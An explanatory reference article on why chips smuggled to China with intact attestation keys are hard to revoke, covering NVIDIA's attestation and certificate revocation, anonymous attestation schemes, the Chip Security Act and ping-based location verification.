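# Revoking a diverted AI chip whose attestation key was never compromised

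## Why a smuggled chip with a valid key is hard to revoke

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces the restrictions, but smugglers still get chips through. A *diverted chip* is a genuine chip that ends up in a place, or with a user, that the export rules forbid. Its *holder* is whoever physically controls it.

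Recent AI accelerators can prove to a remote computer that they are genuine. Each chip holds a secret *attestation key* and uses it to sign statements, called *attestations*, which a *verifier* checks. Once the authorities learn that a chip has been smuggled to China, they could *revoke* its key, meaning that verifiers would refuse everything it signs from then on. Engineers have revoked keys for decades, but usually because the keys had leaked. A diverted chip's key is still secret and its signatures are still genuine, so the only reason to revoke it is where the chip is or who has it. Some attestation schemes also deliberately hide which chip is signing, which leaves no identifier to put on a revocation list.

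### The scale of the smuggling

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much combined computing power as one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The number of those chips is an estimate. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained to Tavenner how researchers make such estimates. They start with the more than ten smuggling schemes known so far from Justice Department indictments and investigative journalism, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security then built statistical models to estimate the rest. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that escapes detection, for which Feldgoise gives 50% and 90% as examples. The true total would be twice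 the detected number at 50% and ten times that number at 90%, so the same evidence fits totals that differ by a factor of five, even before accounting for other errors.

Trade and procurement records yield far smaller numbers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report from the research group C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. Kondi also found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. That comes to roughly $30,000 a chip. At the same price the 50 shipments would hold some 440 chips, about a thousandth of the larger estimate. Kondi thinks these findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume, since the procurement records cover six months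 and the tally includes only chips that the documents mention explicitly. One importer alone, Megaspeed of Singapore, brought in $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, and Kondi traces an ownership structure that may have ties to China. (That is a reason for suspicion. It does not show that Megaspeed diverted any particular chip.)

A revocation scheme may have to handle hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, most of which nobody has yet noticed are missing.

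### One chip's journey

This example is invented, but the GPU's route follows the patterns above. NVIDIA sells the GPU to a server builder, which mounts it in a server and sells the server to a distributor. The distributor passes it to a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this chain as having only a few major distributors, followed by a diffuse worldwide network of smaller resellers. The reseller delivers the server to a data-centre company in Malaysia. So far everyone has obeyed the law. Some months later the company ships the server to Hong Kong, and from there it goes to a data centre in mainland China.

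The people who moved the server are now liable under US export rules, even if they are foreigners, because the rules apply to the goods wherever they go. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builder are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, although they must ask questions if a transaction shows warning signs.

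Smuggling the GPU changes nothing inside it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how the factory fuses a private signing key into the silicon of Blackwell GPUs, and how the design never exposes that key to software, firmware or the host machine. The holder in China therefore does not know the key, but possessing the chip is enough to get signatures from it.

In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, one of them an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left for China. A cryptographic challenge would have exposed the replicas at once, because a fused key is harder to copy than a sticker. But the real servers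 in China would have passed the same challenge.

### What an attestation proves

NVIDIA defines attestation as "cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software to establish trust between parties". Its GPUs do this as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of that mode, describes the attestation procedure, which relies on certificates, signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

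1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The lowest contains the public half of the attestation key, and the GPU's fused device identity key signs it. The next certificate vouches for that device identity key. Three more lead up to NVIDIA's own root certificate, of which the verifier keeps a local copy, so that tampered software cannot slip in a false one.
2. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
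3. The verifier sends a challenge, a fresh random number known as a nonce. The GPU replies with that number and a set of measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and configuration, and signs the whole with its attestation key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old recording as a live reply.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

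If the GPU in China runs NVIDIA's firmware, it passes every check in the same procedure, just as it would in Malaysia or California. It has the certificates it left the factory with, and its firmware measurements match. It also signs the nonce correctly, because it derives its attestation key from the fused secret and the firmware measurements, neither of which depends on location.

NVIDIA built the attestation procedure to stop anyone from reading or altering a customer's data or code, so it is not a design flaw that a diverted GPU passes. The customer wants to know whether the GPU is authentic and properly configured, and a diverted GPU is both. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the threats the procedure should withstand: software attacks, basic physical attacks, rollback to older software, attacks on the cryptography, and replay of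 old data.

### Today's chips sign with a name

Attestation is not anonymous at present. Each GPU has a unique device identity certificate, so a verifier who sees the same certificate twice knows it came from the same GPU, and NVIDIA can recognise the certificate as one it issued. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields that the company's attestation software returns to a verifier, includes a "Universal Entity Id".

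NVIDIA already runs a system for revoking such certificates. Its *API Documentation* describes a live status service that uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol, a common internet standard. The verifier sends a certificate's identifier, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In NVIDIA's example, an answer from 11 September 2024 lists its next update for the following day, so verifiers could learn of a revocation quickly. The verifier can also learn the reason for a revocation, and the software raises a warning if the reason is "CERT_HOLD", which in the general certificate standard means a suspension that the issuer can lift.

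If BIS told NVIDIA that the GPU with a certain certificate was in a Chinese data centre, NVIDIA could revoke the certificate, and verifiers that check its status would then reject the GPU. Neither of the two documents states the grounds on which NVIDIA revokes a device certificate, so diversion may or may not be one of them. NVIDIA or a regulator could settle that policy question without new cryptography. For a chip that attests with its own certificate, the difficult part is finding out that it has moved.

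*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws a comparison with stolen mobile phones. Every phone transmits a unique number when it registers with a network. The network checks the number against a blocklist and refuses the phone if its owner has reported it stolen. The comparison is apt, but the remedy works only if the device identifies itself and its user needs something from the company that checks the list. Today's GPUs identify themselves, but they would no longer do so under anonymous attestation.

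### Attestation without a name

The privacy problem predates AI accelerators. It arose with the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip for computers that some users saw as a way to track them. In an early solution, a trusted intermediary exchanged the module's permanent certificate for a temporary one. But the intermediary knew which module had each temporary certificate, so users lost their privacy if it colluded with a verifier or leaked its records.

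In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a different solution, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), and the industry body responsible for the module adopted it. DAA builds on group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Any member of a group can sign on the group's behalf, and a verifier learns that a member signed but not which one. In an ordinary group signature scheme, a manager holds a key that can identify the signer, which is called *opening* the signature, but DAA has no such key. In *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010), Brickell and Li developed the idea further at Intel under the name EPID. Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys.

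In both schemes, the chip first joins the group by running a protocol with the *issuer*, usually its manufacturer. The chip gets a secret number $f$ and a credential, which is in effect the issuer's signature on $f$. The issuer signs $f$ without learning it, but knows which chip is joining because it must check that the chip is genuine.

When the chip later signs a message, it cannot simply show its credential, because verifiers would recognise the credential the next time. It supplies a zero-knowledge proof instead, a piece of mathematics that convinces the verifier that the chip holds a valid credential on some secret number and reveals nothing else about either. Along with the proof it sends a pair of values $(B, K)$, where

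$$K = B^f.$$

Here $B$ is a random element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly compute $f$ from $B$ and $K$. The proof also shows that the $f$ used to compute $K$ is the one the issuer certified.

The verifier needs only one public key for the whole group. It checks the proof against that key, then computes $B^{f'}$ for each secret key $f'$ on a list of leaked keys. If a result equals $K$, the signature came from that leaked key, and the verifier rejects the signature.

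Brickell and Li define anonymity by a game. An adversary sets up the whole system in the role of the issuer, collects signatures from any chips it likes, and may even extract the keys of some of them. It then picks two chips whose keys it has not extracted. A referee tosses a coin $b$ and returns a signature from one of the two, and the adversary makes a guess $b'$ as to which. The scheme is anonymous if no feasible adversary does noticeably better than chance, that is, if

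$$\left|\Pr[b = b'] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

is negligible. Since the adversary plays the issuer, this is anonymity against the manufacturer too.

It also implies *unlinkability*, meaning that nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. If signatures were linkable, the adversary could collect a signature from each chip beforehand, compare, and win every time. The random $B$ prevents this. Two signatures from one chip contain the pairs $(B_1, B_1^f)$ and $(B_2, B_2^f)$, and deciding whether the exponent is the same in both is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible in suitable groups. DAA also lets the parties fix $B$ for a given purpose, for example by deriving it from the verifier's name. The chip then produces the same $K$ every time, so its signatures for that purpose become linkable.

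### A leaked key and a moved chip

When an attacker breaks into a chip, extracts $f$ and posts it on the internet, the people who run the revocation list can find the key and add it. From then on, the test $B^{f'} = K$ identifies every signature made with that key, including old ones. The chip therefore loses its past anonymity as well, which Brickell and Li intend as a penalty. DAA has a gap even for extracted keys, because the list-keepers can't add a key that the attacker keeps private. EPID fills this gap with *signature-based revocation*, which blocks the unknown chip behind a given signature by making every signer prove that it did not produce that signature.

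With a diverted chip there is no $f'$ to compare against, because $f$ is still in the silicon. Nor has anybody forged anything. The security definition rules out valid signatures by people who hold no unrevoked key, and the holder in China has the use of an unrevoked key in a perfectly good chip. Brickell and Li's correctness condition makes the point formally. Write $sk_i$ for the private key of chip $i$, $\Sigma_i$ for the set of all signatures it has made, and pRL and sRL for the lists of revoked keys and revoked signatures. Then a signature by chip $i$ is valid

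$$\iff (sk_i \notin \text{pRL}) \wedge (\Sigma_i \cap \text{sRL} = \emptyset).$$

The definition of a correct signature scheme does not mention location, so it requires a verifier to accept a valid signature from a diverted GPU.

Brickell and Li write that if a device is stolen or resold, its key needs no revocation, "as it is a valid platform". They were right for their purposes, since a film studio that sends protected video to a graphics chip cares whether the chip will guard the video, and a stolen chip guards it as well as any other. But export control depends on who has the chip and where it is, which they set aside. They also expected revocation to be rare, because extracting a key would take a physical attack, and they used this to defend the apparent inefficiency of their method. That defence no longer holds if anything like 450,000 chips are in the wrong country.

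Anonymity also makes the diverted chip harder to identify. If a verifier somehow learns that a signature came from China, today's certificates show which GPU made it. DAA shows only that the GPU belongs to a group, which may include every GPU of that model ever sold.

### Why anyone would want anonymity

Despite the trouble it causes, anonymous attestation of AI chips deserves consideration because a permanent identifier can reveal how many chips a company owns and who is using them. A cloud company that lets customers attest its GPUs gives them a permanent identifier for each one, and customers who pool these identifiers can start to estimate how many GPUs the company owns. NVIDIA could learn more. Each query to its status service contains a certificate's identifier, so the company could in principle watch a new cluster come online, or notice that GPUs it sold to one firm are now being used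 by another. An AI developer that keeps the size of its clusters secret has commercial reasons to object. A foreign government may object more, because NVIDIA's log of these queries would amount to an inventory of the country's computing hardware, held by a company under American jurisdiction.

Governments take such fears seriously. In July 2025, after American legislators had called for tracking functions in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. China's objections are unsurprising because it is the target of the controls, but lawful buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf could raise the same ones, and a location scheme depends on lawful buyers' cooperation.

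Brickell and Li object that a manager who can open signatures can identify the device that made any signature, at any time, without its user knowing. They left opening out so that users who do not find their device on the revocation list can be sure that nobody, including the issuer, is tracing it. IAPS takes a similar position on location. The mechanisms it discusses would let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, and would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring".

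Anonymity protects a signer more when its *cohort*, the set of chips among which it is hidden, is larger. A signature reveals almost nothing about its origin if it could have come from any of a million GPUs of the same model, but a good deal if only forty of them could have sent that attestation.

Few detailed proposals exist for anonymous attestation of AI accelerators. The closest seems to be *Penrose* (2025), which cites a 2016 anonymous attestation scheme by Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, but it addresses privacy-preserving performance profiling of GPUs in everyday use, not export control. Anonymous attestation is therefore still only a design option for them. There is a strong case against adopting it, since identifiable certificates and a service for revoking them already exist. The case for it depends on a guess that owners will more willingly accept location checks if the checks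 do not also expose their inventory. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on buyers of AI chips.

### Three questions for any scheme

A valid signature cannot show whether the chip was seen in a forbidden place, so the verifier needs *reports*, which are attestations that carry evidence of the chip's location.

A device certificate immediately identifies the chip that signed an attestation. Under an anonymous scheme, revoking a chip requires a way either to identify the signer or to block it without learning its identity.

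A verifier can reject a chip's signature only if the chip sends one. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, and it serves customers who want proof before they entrust secrets to a machine. A holder who runs private workloads in a private building may have no such customers. That holder loses nothing by never sending a report, unless someone has arranged for missing reports to have consequences.

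## Deciding what revocation should take away from the chip

A revoked chip can still compute, because revocation is an entry in a list that verifiers check, and a GPU can multiply matrices without being verified. If a laboratory in Shanghai were halfway through training a model on smuggled GPUs and NVIDIA revoked all their certificates, the training would still finish on schedule.

Revocation hurts a chip's holder only if someone refuses them something because an attestation fails. That refusal is voluntary, because a revoked chip's signature is still mathematically valid and verifiers check the revocation list in a separate step. A customer who does not mind where the chip came from can check the signature and ignore the list.

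### What a holder would miss

How much revocation hurts the holder depends on how they use the chip. A cloud company that rents out smuggled GPUs would suffer more than a laboratory that secretly trains its own models in its own building, because the cloud company has to satisfy its customers.

Confidential computing already depends on attestation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill discussed below, notes that major cloud providers use attestation to ensure the integrity of workloads. Once NVIDIA revoked the cloud company's chips, the company would lose any customer who requires a valid certificate before handing over secret data. The laboratory would lose nothing, because it runs its own machines and has no outside operator to hide its data from.

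Cloud marketplaces, where owners rent out spare GPUs to strangers, could require a recent attestation report that was accepted before they list a machine. The cloud company would then lose some foreign business if it had been advertising smuggled chips there, but the laboratory would not be affected.

Revocation could cut off updates, which even a secretive laboratory wants from NVIDIA. The company could release firmware and drivers only to chips that attest successfully. The laboratory's old driver would keep working, though, so the loss would matter only gradually, as new AI software stopped supporting that driver. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because NVIDIA offers its data-centre drivers on a public website and one downloaded copy serves a whole cluster. To keep updates from revoked chips, the company would have to prepare a separate copy of each one for every chip, which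 would burden lawful owners too. If NVIDIA revoked a lawful owner's chip by mistake, that owner would go without security fixes until somebody corrected the error.

NVIDIA or the server builder could also refuse warranty repairs. A holder in China has probably given those up already, since returning a broken GPU would reveal its serial number.

Revocation could lower a chip's resale value, because a second-hand buyer can look up the chip's certificate before paying. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that might be a substantial loss, at least where buyers want an unrevoked certificate. Buyers who know the chip was smuggled have less reason to care, and the laboratory loses nothing until it sells.

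NVIDIA has also recently begun to use its control over the supply of new chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) says the company also demands customer lists from neoclouds, firms that buy its GPUs and rent out the computing power, before allocating them chips. A neocloud that secretly passed chips on to China would have a lot to lose if one were found there. The laboratory has no account with NVIDIA to lose, though its suppliers may.

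For a holder that runs its own models in secret, then, revocation takes away almost nothing this year and perhaps some software support later.

### When it pays to report

The holder also decides whether to send reports at all. The small model of that decision below is original to this reference, and its dollar figures are only illustrative.

Suppose the holder of a diverted chip can either send a report or stay silent. Silence earns nothing and costs nothing. If the holder reports, there is a probability $q$ that the report reveals the forbidden place. Otherwise the verifier accepts the report, and the holder earns $B$, which might be a month's income from customers who insist on attestation. If the report does reveal the place, the holder earns nothing and loses $E$, the cost of being identified. The expected value of reporting is

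$$(1-q)B - qE,$$

so reporting beats silence when

$$(1-q)B > qE.$$

The holder in China is mostly out of reach of American courts, but $E$ can still be large. Investigators can trace an identified chip to the distributor that sold it and then to the people who moved it. The holder may lose its supplier and any chips still on order.

If revocation is the only consequence and nobody learns which chip it was, then $E = 0$ and the value of reporting is $(1-q)B$, which is never negative. Even if the check catches 99 reports in 100, the holder might as well try, because a revoked chip gains the holder nothing from attestation, and neither does a chip that never reports. An anonymous scheme that blocks a chip without identifying it works this way. Its attraction for a regulator is that holders have no reason to stop reporting, and every failed report is evidence that a diverted chip exists.

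Now let identification cost something. The holder is indifferent when $(1-q)B = qE$, which gives a break-even probability of

$$q^* = \frac{B}{B+E}.$$

With $B = \$500$ and $E = \$100{,}000$,

$$q^* = \frac{500}{100{,}500} \approx 0.5\%.$$

A holder who thinks the chance of exposure is above the break-even of about 0.5% will stay silent. If $B$ were ten times larger, or $E$ ten times smaller, the break-even would rise to about 4.8%. For the secretive laboratory, $B$ is close to zero, so the break-even is too.

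It makes no difference if the holder plans to report every month until something goes wrong. Let $V$ be the value of that plan. Each month the holder either earns $B$ and carries on, or pays $E$ and stops, so

$$V = (1-q)(B+V) - qE, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad V = \frac{(1-q)B - qE}{q}.$$

This is positive exactly when a single report is worth sending. At the break-even the holder gets 200 reports accepted, on average, before one exposes it. They earn $100,000 in all, which is what exposure costs. (The calculation assumes that each report carries a fresh and equal risk. In practice a chip that has passed once from a given building will probably pass again, so a holder who survives the first report has more reason to continue.)

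Under these assumptions, even a weak location check would stop most holders from reporting. A check that exposed only 10% of false reports would be a poor security test, but that rate is twenty times the break-even. The system for identifying holders would then seldom be used. Silent holders would give up $B$, which is a small gain for enforcement. Harsher consequences for being identified would give holders more reason to stay silent, without limiting the computing they do while silent. These results follow from assuming that silence carries no penalty, and a regulator might be able to impose one.

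### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in May 2025. It would require exporters to have some way to tell whether an advanced chip has been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

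Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of 4 December they had not released the final text. The Act is not yet law, and its details may still change.

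Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern".

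The Act defines such a mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and then gives examples. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version that the bill's House sponsor offered for the defence bill in June, lists four:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, from a company with American headquarters or another body that the Secretary considers reliable, that no chips are missing;
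- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted *landmark server* at a known place times the chip's replies;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The "attestations" in this list are a company's assurances about its stock, not signatures from a chip. The Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms and could satisfy the Act with in-person inspections alone.

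Huizenga's text defines a destination of concern as a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary names. The term applies only to places, so a Chinese company that secretly took over a cluster in Malaysia would not have moved the chips to a destination of concern, even if the export rules forbade it to use them. A different rule addresses part of that problem. Faisal reports that since 19 November 2026, data centres abroad have needed an American licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China.

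The deadlines are now longer. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, but the committee allowed a year, so exporters might not need a mechanism until December 2027 if the Act became law this month. The committee also gave the Secretary two years to assess improved mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Rehman calculates that the improvements might arrive about four years after enactment, and objects that this is far too slow.

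#### The duty to report

The committee's version also orders the Commerce Department to issue a final rule within a year requiring companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Companies would get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. They would also have to report evidence of tampering.

The wording matters for the model above, because a chip that sends no reports has not confirmed anything. If the exporter relies on location reports, a long silence would itself trigger a notice to BIS, so going silent would have a consequence. That consequence might be minor, since a notice only starts an inquiry, and it would fall first on the company named in the exporter's records, which may have sold the chip long before. Even so, this provision is stronger than the one the Center for AI Safety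 Action Fund describes, under which companies notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The reporting requirement may not survive, because Huizenga's June text provides only that the final rule "may include" it, so the Secretary could leave it out. Whether failing to report has any consequence depends heavily on which verb ends up in the defence bill.

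BIS would also need people to read the notices. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. Ten people could not individually follow up on tens of thousands of chips that fail to report.

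#### Where revocation fits

None of these provisions requires anyone to revoke anything. The Act deals with detecting when a chip has moved and leaves the consequences to existing export law. NVIDIA could presumably still revoke certificates voluntarily.

The June text limits what the Act can require of the chip itself. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes it stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the same words and concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

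Under this clause, the Act would not direct the Secretary to mandate a kill switch, but it does not stop a manufacturer from building one. A later item in the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law.

Ordinary revocation probably falls outside the clause, because the chip can still compute as before. However, a chip maker that sells attestation as a feature, or a cloud company whose business depends on confidential computing, might argue that the ability to produce an accepted attestation is a "functionality". A licence that stops the chip from computing when it expires is much closer to what the clause describes.

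Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, so the Act would not guarantee an anonymous attestation scheme that required new circuits. The text also allows the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and Rehman wants this record to be compulsory. If BIS kept such a record, anonymous reports could still hide a company's inventory from customers and marketplaces, but they would hide little from the American government.

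### The dispute over kill switches

Almost everybody in the public debate says they oppose kill switches. They disagree about whether a location check is a step towards one.

NVIDIA came out against backdoors and kill switches in 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned the security of its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes its slogan as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the company called backdoors and kill switches bad ideas for GPUs in general, whoever might control them. That view has a serious security argument behind it. A command that disables chips in a smuggler's data centre could also disable chips in a hospital's, and anyone who stole the means to send it could hold a large part of the world's AI computing to ransom. Opponents of the bill cite the Clipper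 Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. Security experts warned that the access would weaken the encryption for everyone, and the government abandoned the project.

NVIDIA also had commercial reasons. According to Transformer, the company saw tracking and backdoors as the same problem because both make foreign customers distrust its products. It has since softened its position on tracking. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Three days earlier, the company had announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin,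 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

That software checks the identity and location of GPUs and already covers more than 100,000 of them. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says the software is neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote shutdown system, and that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts or whether it applies to older equipment. NVIDIA now accepts that it should know where its customers' chips are, but not that anyone should be able to turn them off.

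The bill's supporters also stop short of asking for chips to be disabled. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that the bill would make export controls more effective and make it harder for China to get the most advanced American chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal quotes her. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the most detailed case, stressing that location software could not affect a chip's performance and that a chip would go on processing AI workloads "exactly as designed, even if moved to a different location". This is a good answer to the charge that the bill contains a kill switch, but it also means that a smuggler who gets a chip past the border keeps all of its computing power.

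Semiconductor companies object even to the location check. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer quotes their request for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, and their warning that the measures might cost too much and still fail. They also wanted the technology validated at global scale first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the same companies oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. The feasibility objection has weakened. Newsroom America relays a report by MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. But software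 that works on cooperative customers' machines has not thereby been shown to work against an owner who wants to deceive it.

The trade bodies' objection is stronger for data centres that keep their machines off outside networks for security, because chips there cannot respond to a landmark server even when their owners are honest. The Act would let these owners rely on audits or company assurances instead, so a regulator could not treat every unresponsive chip as smuggled.

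Industry groups also warn that tracked chips would be less competitive. According to Transformer, that could defeat the policy, because foreign governments that come to see American chips as surveillance equipment may turn to Huawei, whose chips the US government cannot check. To address this concern, Huizenga's text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Supporters reply that verification would let the United States sell more freely to countries it now restricts for fear of smuggling.

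Chinese regulators fear that the United States could track or disable chips that Chinese companies have bought legally. Beijing's objections have widened since it summoned NVIDIA over the H20 in 2025. When Congress moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill in July 2026, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Lawful buyers in any country could reasonably ask what an American company, or the government that regulates it, might do to their chips in a political dispute.

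Promising "no kill switch" only partly settles what revocation should take away, because revocation can do similar damage to a business that depends on attestation. A cloud company in the Gulf that sells only confidential computing would lose its income the day NVIDIA revoked its certificates, even though every chip still worked. A regulator who wants revocation to hurt smugglers more will be tempted to make updates, marketplace listings and resale depend on a chip's revocation status too. For lawful owners, each addition makes revocation more like the kill switch that both NVIDIA and the bill's supporters have rejected. The additions would have the least effect on the laboratory in Shanghai, which needs few of these things.

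## Getting evidence of where the chip is

No one can revoke a diverted chip until someone learns that it has moved. A GPU contains nothing that detects its location. Satellite signals rarely penetrate a data centre, and IAPS warns that they are easy to fake. The host computer's internet address gives a rough location, but internet addresses were not designed to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Most proposals therefore favour *delay-based location verification*, or ping-based verification, which measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer cannot have come from far away.

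### From a reply time to a distance

Suppose a cloud company says that one of its GPUs is in Singapore, where there is a landmark server. The check has four steps.

1. The server generates a fresh random number, sends it to the GPU and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the number with its attestation key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives. It checks the signature afterwards, so that the checking time does not count.
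4. The server converts the measured time into a maximum distance.

As in ordinary attestation, the fresh number stops the holder from preparing an answer in advance. The chip does not need an accurate clock, since the server does all the timing.

If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$ at most, the distance $d$ between the server and the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

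The 2 is there because the signal has to go out and come back. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds (ms), the GPU is at most 750 km from the server, because light in a vacuum covers 300 km per ms. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so the GPU is in neither. The measurement can't show where the GPU is within the 750 km, so it could still be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra.

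The result depends on the choice of $v$. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond, which would shrink the limit to 500 km. But that figure is safe only if the reply went through fibre all the way. In a 2024 study for IAPS, Brass and Aarne give the example of a landmark in Osaka timing a chip in Tokyo, using a real network measurement of 4.665 ms each way. At fibre speed, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and they conclude that it is not plausibly in China. At the speed of light, the limit is 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test could no longer clear a chip that really is in Tokyo. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne suspect that the speed-of-light limit would often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps in more than half of cases.

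More landmarks would help. A landmark can clear a chip only if the calculated limit on the chip's distance is smaller than the landmark's own distance from forbidden territory. For a landmark in Singapore, that allows a reply time of about 13 ms, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light. Hanoi is only about 135 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 ms, including the time the GPU takes to sign. Every extra millisecond, whatever causes it, adds 150 km to the limit. Brass and Aarne would place a few landmarks on each continent far from China and Russia, but roughly one for each major city or subregion in East Asia.

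### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The time a chip takes to reply gives only an upper limit on its distance, because a signal can't travel faster than light but can easily be delayed. Brass and Aarne traced an 11,050 km network route from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. They also cite an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At the speed of light, a 356 ms round trip limits the distance to 53,400 km. That is more than the Earth's circumference, so the reply can't be used to narrow down where the chip is.

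In Brass and Aarne's second example, a chip in Shanghai responds to the landmark in Osaka. The signal takes 24.24 ms each way, so at fibre speed the chip can be at most 4,848 km from Osaka. Shanghai and Tokyo are both within that distance, and a chip in Tokyo with a badly congested connection could produce the same delay. They conclude only that China "cannot be ruled out" and that somebody should investigate.

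A fast reply is evidence that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. An honest owner has good reason to make the chip answer quickly, while the holder of a diverted chip can always get an inconclusive result by letting it answer slowly. Well-resourced owners may also be able to distort the measurements, so even a fast reply is not conclusive.

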